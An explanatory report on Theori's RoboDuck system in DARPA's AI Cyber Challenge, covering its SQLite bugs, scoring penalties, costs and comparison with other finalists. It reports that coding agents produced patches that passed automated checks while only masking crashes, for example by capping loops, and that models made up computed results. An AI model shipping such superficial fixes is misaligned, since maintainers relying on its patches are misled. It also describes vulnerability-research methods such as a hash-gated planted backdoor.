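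The two SQLite bugs came from another practice round, whose harness could run any database command. RoboDuck found many crashes the organisers hadn't planned, and Theori considered at least two of them security problems. Both were in zipfile, an extension for reading and writing ZIP archives. In one, SQLite wrote past the end of a block of memory while adding a file to an archive. RoboDuck patched this bug before it had a PoV, but the PoV showed that the patch was incomplete, so RoboDuck wrote another patch. In the other, SQLite read past the end of a block of memory when it opened a corrupt archive. To trigger it, the agent had to build a carefully malformed ZIP file and place it inside a database query. RoboDuck also patched this bug before it had a PoV, and that patch worked.

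The zipfile bugs affected SQLite's command-line shell and any program whose developers had added the zipfile extension, but not programs that used only the standard SQLite library. According to SQLite's documentation, developers have to compile or load the extension separately, though most builds of the shell include it. In the crash log, the faulty functions are in `shell.c`, the shell's source file. Theori makes the bugs sound more widespread by saying that zipfile is "enabled by default" and noting that SQLite is in every major web browser, as well as in cars and planes.

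Theori says SQLite fixed both bugs on 5 August 2025. SQLite's *Check-in [d04c30b9f2]* (2025) from that day changes only the zipfile code, to improve its "defenses against corrupt ZIP archives". It doesn't name Theori, so only the date and component link it to Theori's bugs, and the description fits the second bug better than the first. In December, the forum user cnwangjihe (2025) reported another flaw in the extension, in *Possible uninitialized heap memory leak in zipfile extension*.

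SQLite's developers also keep a list of CVEs, the catalogue entries for publicly reported vulnerabilities. In August 2026, the list included the December flaw but not the flaws fixed in August. The developers regard most CVEs about SQLite as ordinary bugs, because an attacker usually needs to be able to run arbitrary database commands first, as RoboDuck's harness could. They also dismiss six entries from 2026 as unreproducible and apparently hallucinated by AI. RoboDuck's two reports, by contrast, came with inputs that crashed the program.

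### Failed patches and wasted attempts

In the nginx trace, the agent had trouble applying a patch. RoboDuck can usually place a diff that doesn't quite match the file, but nginx had similar code in several places, so the system couldn't tell where the change belonged. After the patch failed repeatedly, the agent read more of the file and tried a more complicated patch, which also failed. It then succeeded with four separate changes. Theori's choice of patch format had caused these failures.

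Theori planted its own bugs in Tomcat, which has about 420,000 lines of Java. One was a backdoor that opened only if the SHA-256 hash (a digital fingerprint) of some data began with a certain value. Random changes to the data are unlikely to pass such a check, but an agent that reads the code can write a program to search for data that does. Theori says its agents could pass the check.

The untrimmed Tika logs, eight files covering the PoV attempts from one test run, give a better idea of the usual waste. Some attempts ended because a parallel agent had already succeeded, while others pursued false alarms or bugs that the agents judged impossible to trigger in that build. Theori says the other projects had similar numbers of attempts before it trimmed their logs, and that each cost hundreds of dollars in total.

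In one Tika attempt, the agent worked from a report of a path traversal bug, in which an archive makes a program use a file outside the intended folder. The agent first built ZIP files with Python's standard library, but Tika handled them safely. It then noticed that TAR archives might work, switched to a different harness and succeeded on the first try. The bug may not have mattered for security, but it could have earned points in the contest.

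A reader could estimate a success rate for that one run from the Tika logs, but would first have to decide which reports described real bugs that a harness could reach. For some reports, the main evidence is an agent's own claim that the bug was impossible to trigger.

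## How RoboDuck performed, and what others have made of it

The scored final is better evidence of RoboDuck's performance than the published traces, because DARPA set the tasks and judged every submission. RoboDuck earned 210.7 points, close behind Trail of Bits with 219.4 and far behind Team Atlanta with 392.8.

Zhang and colleagues presented their study of the contest at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They worked from the seven released codebases, the teams' technical reports, the organisers' database of tasks and results, and questionnaires and meetings with the teams. At least two authors checked each part of the technical analysis. They did not rerun any finalist's system, so the performance figures come from the contest. For comparison, they tried a plain fuzzer and two coding agents on the same bugs.

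Many of the authors had a stake in the result. Taesoo Kim led Team Atlanta, and others come from the groups behind two other finalists, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse. Six work at Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the contest. None lists Theori as an employer, though the teams reviewed the passages about them. Readers can check the scores against DARPA's figures, but the explanations of why a system did well or badly depend more on the authors' judgment.

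### The penalty that cost second place

At the prize ceremony, DARPA's programme manager, Carney, showed each team's points by category before the accuracy penalty (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The totals before the penalty, and the penalties, can be calculated.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Before penalty | Penalty | Final score | Correct submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
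| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | 393.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 | 91% |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 220.0 | 0.6 | 219.4 | 89% |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | 227.0 | 16.3 | 210.7 | 44% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | 167.2 | 13.5 | 153.7 | 54% |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 136.0 | 0.1 | 135.9 | 95% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 105.4 | 0.3 | 105.0 | 89% |
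| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 43% |

Theori was seven points ahead of Trail of Bits before the penalty for inaccuracy and 8.7 points behind after it. If it had lost less than half as many points to the penalty, it would have kept second place and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million.

DARPA's accuracy multiplier for each task is 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the fraction of submissions that are accurate, so the penalty starts small and grows faster as accuracy falls. A system loses 6% of a task's points when half of its submissions are accurate, 32% when a quarter are and 66% when a tenth are. If RoboDuck proved and patched one bug and then sent eight surplus patches for it, only two of its ten submissions would be accurate, and it would lose 41% of its points for that task.

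Theori's errors were also uneven across tasks. If DARPA had applied the formula once to the whole round, Theori would have lost about 21.6 points for its 44% accuracy. It lost 16.3, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that most of its invalid submissions came in bursts on a few tasks. Over the final, 61.8% of its PoVs and 31.7% of its patches were accurate, compared with a patch accuracy of about 80% for both Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits.

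Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause was that RoboDuck generated patches in parallel without removing enough of the duplicates. If several bug candidates describe the same flaw in different words, each can get its own patch, and all but one of those patches are superfluous. RoboDuck, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse were the only systems that submitted patches without a PoV, and they had the lowest shares of correct submissions. They were also the only three that didn't calculate the smallest set of patches covering their known PoVs, so the scores don't separate the effect of patching without a PoV from the effect of duplication. Someone reusing RoboDuck's patcher would benefit from fixing the duplication first, because doing so loses no correct patches.

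Bundles affected the scores more than one might expect from the rules. Theori got 17 of its 19 bundles right, and Team Atlanta got 35 of 36. Bundles account for about 86 points of Team Atlanta's 182-point lead over Theori, patches for 69, and PoVs for 25. Across all seven teams, eight bundles were wrong, seven of them because the patch had failed.

### Strong in Java, weaker in C

RoboDuck earned 31.6 points for PoVs in Java after penalties, the most of any team. Fuzzing Brain followed with 29.7 and Team Atlanta with 27.0. Java brought in half of Theori's final score, compared with less than a third for each of the two teams that finished above it. RoboDuck did this well even though Theori had left its conventional static analyser out of the Java side, so the Java candidates had to come from models reading the code or from the fuzzer. The Fuzzing Brain team also claims the most Java PoVs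 on its website. The two results can both be true, because points depend on speed and accuracy as well as the number of PoVs.

RoboDuck earned only 22.7 points for PoVs in C, while Team Atlanta earned 52.6 and 42-b3yond-6ug earned 49.1. Both of those teams had invested heavily in fuzzing. The comparison is a little unfair to RoboDuck because some of the C tasks that were easiest for a fuzzer, such as the five bugs planted in the proxy program shadowsocks, came later in the round, when RoboDuck was failing or had already stopped.

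Theori also won DARPA's award for finding more real, previously unknown bugs in Java than any other team. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode about the final, Theori's Tyler Nighswander says the team had expected to solve planted bugs and was surprised during development when RoboDuck kept finding real ones that the software's developers didn't know about. DARPA announced in August 2025 that the seven teams had found 18 such bugs in total. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects, and the teams had patched 12 of the bugs.

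### Why RoboDuck stopped scoring

DARPA released the tasks in seven phases. RoboDuck's score levelled off after the fourth, and Trail of Bits' after the third. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the Wireshark task in phase three, with its terabyte of compiled files, triggered both plateaus. During phase three, RoboDuck's telemetry (the status data it sent to the organisers) still showed model activity for a project from phase one, so it may also have failed to clean up after finished tasks.

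This evidence is circumstantial. Each team chose which telemetry to send, and RoboDuck kept scoring for a phase after the supposed trigger. A disk that filled gradually would explain the delay, but so would an unrelated fault. Theori's overview post, published the day the results came out, mentions neither the stop nor the penalty, though a full disk would be consistent with the failures in supporting code that the post describes from testing.

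Most of the other finalists had similar problems. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered, and 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a fault in its submission code. Even the winning system, built by Team Atlanta, silently failed on every task based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents. Team Atlanta says it narrowly avoided another failure just before the deadline. Its system skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path, and the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names. The team's first lesson from the contest is that robustness comes before everything else.

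What RoboDuck would have scored if it had kept running can't be reliably estimated by scaling up its points. Scaling its 210.7 points from four phases to seven gives about 369, but the same calculation for Trail of Bits, from three phases to seven, gives 512, far more than any team scored. In the DARPA episode, Carney calls the scoreboard an accurate record of the contest but "not an accurate representation of their potential".

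### What it cost

Theori spent about $31,800 in the final, $11,500 of it on models and the rest on cloud machines, and earned 6.6 points per $1,000. Team Atlanta spent roughly $103,500 (87% of its cloud budget and 59% of its model credits) and earned 3.8 points per $1,000. Zhang and colleagues ranked Theori first on this measure, and DARPA gave Theori an award for spending the least per patched vulnerability.

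These comparisons are unreliable because RoboDuck stopped early. Theori's bill covers about four phases of useful work, and nobody knows what the other three would have cost or earned. RoboDuck might have looked even cheaper if it had reached the easy bugs in the later tasks, or more expensive if those tasks had produced thousands of false reports for its agents to study. Theori had also reserved a fixed number of machines, so some of the bill may be for computers that sat idle after the failure. Dividing the total by all 53 projects gives a rough planning figure of $600 per project, but the average cost of the projects RoboDuck actually worked on must have been higher.

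### Was RoboDuck the only system whose models wrote PoVs?

In its overview post, Theori says that having language models write PoVs directly was "not a choice taken by other teams". The released code contradicts this. Zhang and colleagues found PoV-writing agents in five of the seven systems.

| System | Where its bug candidates came from | What its PoV agent could draw on |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDuck (Theori) | Models and Infer | Code, coverage, logs, debugger |
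| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | Models, the static analyser CodeQL, lists of risky operations | Code, call paths, coverage, logs, debugger |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | No separate search for candidates | Code |
| FuzzingBrain (Fuzzing Brain) | Models | Code, call paths, logs |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | Models, CodeQL, a second analyser and a measure of how unusual the code is | Code, call paths, coverage, logs, debugger |

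Theori's post also claims, more narrowly, that only RoboDuck had a full pipeline for producing PoVs without fuzzing or symbolic execution (a way of solving mathematically for inputs that reach a given line of code). FuzzingBrain seems to have had one too. Its models picked the candidates, filtered them and wrote the inputs, and its only other method was to run ordinary fuzzers in parallel. The day before Theori's post, Trail of Bits reported that about 90% of FuzzingBrain's PoVs came from direct reasoning by a model. FuzzingBrain's team calls this approach "LLM-first" and says they pioneered it.

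Theori may not have known, since most of the code came out that day or later. Its description of more cautious rivals, which used models only to help a fuzzer, does fit 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse. RoboDuck stands out for how much it relies on agents. Zhang and colleagues describe its architecture as the most agentic of the seven, and single out its use of token probabilities to rank candidates.

The approach did well. Together, the finalists triggered 22 planted bugs that parallel fuzzing alone had missed, 14 of them in Java. Fifteen were in delta-mode tasks, which include a code change that shows a model where to look. Many of the 22 required an input in a strict format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, or one that would survive URL decoding or decompression. A fuzzer's random changes rarely produce such inputs, but a model can often work out the format from the code.

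No team solved two of the bugs planted in the network tool curl. Triggering them required inputs that the agent had to encrypt or scramble correctly, and models kept making up the results instead of computing them. Only Trail of Bits found a planted integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d, although a fuzzer could reach it. The overflow goes unnoticed unless the system runs the program with a particular sanitizer. RoboDuck missed it, though it had triggered the same general type of overflow in FreeRDP during practice.

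### General coding agents on the same bugs

General coding agents have improved quickly since Theori wrote most of its patcher in 2024, which raises the question of whether a purpose-built patcher is still worth having. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, one of the patching agents from Atlantis, on the 63 bugs that the organisers had planted in the scored tasks. Both agents ran under laboratory conditions, where they did not have to share machines with dozens of other tasks.

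Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check. The researchers then read them and judged 20 to be wrong, leaving 33. MultiRetrieval produced 57 that passed the checks, of which they judged 31 to be correct. Some of the bad patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by capping how many times an endless loop could run. Others closed one path to the bug but left another open, or changed the program's behaviour in ways its tests didn't cover. One patch for the image library libavif made the program draw edges in the wrong colours.

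RoboDuck's own automatic checks would have had the same blind spot. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate finalists added at least one safeguard, such as testing each patch against several PoVs, fuzzing the patched program for a few minutes, or having a model review earlier failures. RoboDuck already tested patches against every PoV it had, so fuzzing and model review are the obvious additions.

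The finalists together fixed 16 bugs that neither agent could fix, and the agents fixed nine that no finalist had. The first count favors the finalists because it pools seven systems against two agents. The second probably has more to do with the finalists' missing PoVs and overloaded machines than with poor patching. Claude Code's 62% rate of correct patches can't be fairly compared with RoboDuck's 31.7%, because the contest counted duplicates as errors and the laboratory test did not.

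My reading of "hand-built" advantages has to stay narrow here: the results support purpose-built systems as a group, not RoboDuck's patcher in particular.

 For newer agents, Zhang and colleagues point to a follow-up by the winning team, *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*.

### Running the finalists' systems outside the contest

Chin and colleagues examined all seven codebases and concluded in 2026 that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams", for three reasons. Each team had built its own version of the same basic services, such as budget tracking and patch testing. The systems were built to run in the contest's cloud environment, which no longer exists. And each was a single block whose components couldn't be cleanly separated and reused.

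The verdict is too harsh for RoboDuck on the second point. Chin and colleagues' own comparison lists RoboDuck, Buttercup and FuzzingBrain as having standalone versions that run on one machine. RoboDuck is also fairly light, with one container image of its own to Artiphishell's 53, and it stores its records in SQLite instead of a separate database server. Atlantis needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage.

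The third point does apply to RoboDuck. For example, someone who wants only its PoV agent has to separate it from the code that schedules jobs, builds projects and manages containers.

Chin and colleagues address this with OSS-CRS, a framework that runs such systems locally on any project packaged for OSS-Fuzz. The user lists the systems in one file and sets processor, memory and model spending limits for each, and the framework passes test inputs, PoVs and patches between them. The team first moved Atlantis, which several of them had worked on, and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects. Moving RoboDuck would probably mean replacing the code that sends builds to remote machines, because OSS-CRS does that job itself.

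Besides its two contest entries, Trail of Bits released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop, and it now presents Buttercup as suitable for anything from one laptop to a company's cluster. RoboDuck can also run on a single machine, but Theori has archived the code and does not support it. Buttercup is the easier start for a small team that wants a tool to use right away, while RoboDuck has more to offer someone studying how far agents can take over the work.

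DARPA offered each finalist up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000, for getting its technology into critical software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has formed a group to continue work on the finalists' tools. One of OpenSSF's lessons is that these systems should read a project's documentation to learn what its maintainers accept as a security bug before reporting anything. For example, RoboDuck found bugs in SQLite, but SQLite's developers treat most bugs of that type as ordinary bugs rather than security bugs.

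Outside reviewers have mostly focused on the design. cr0nu3 treats RoboDuck as a lesson in building effective agents, and warns readers of possible minor inaccuracies. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* credits Theori's agents with "minimizing hallucinations". That is hard to reconcile with the final, where about two-thirds of RoboDuck's patches counted as inaccurate.

Theori announced its commercial product, Xint Code, on 15 December 2025. The archived RoboDuck code does not show how well the newer product works.
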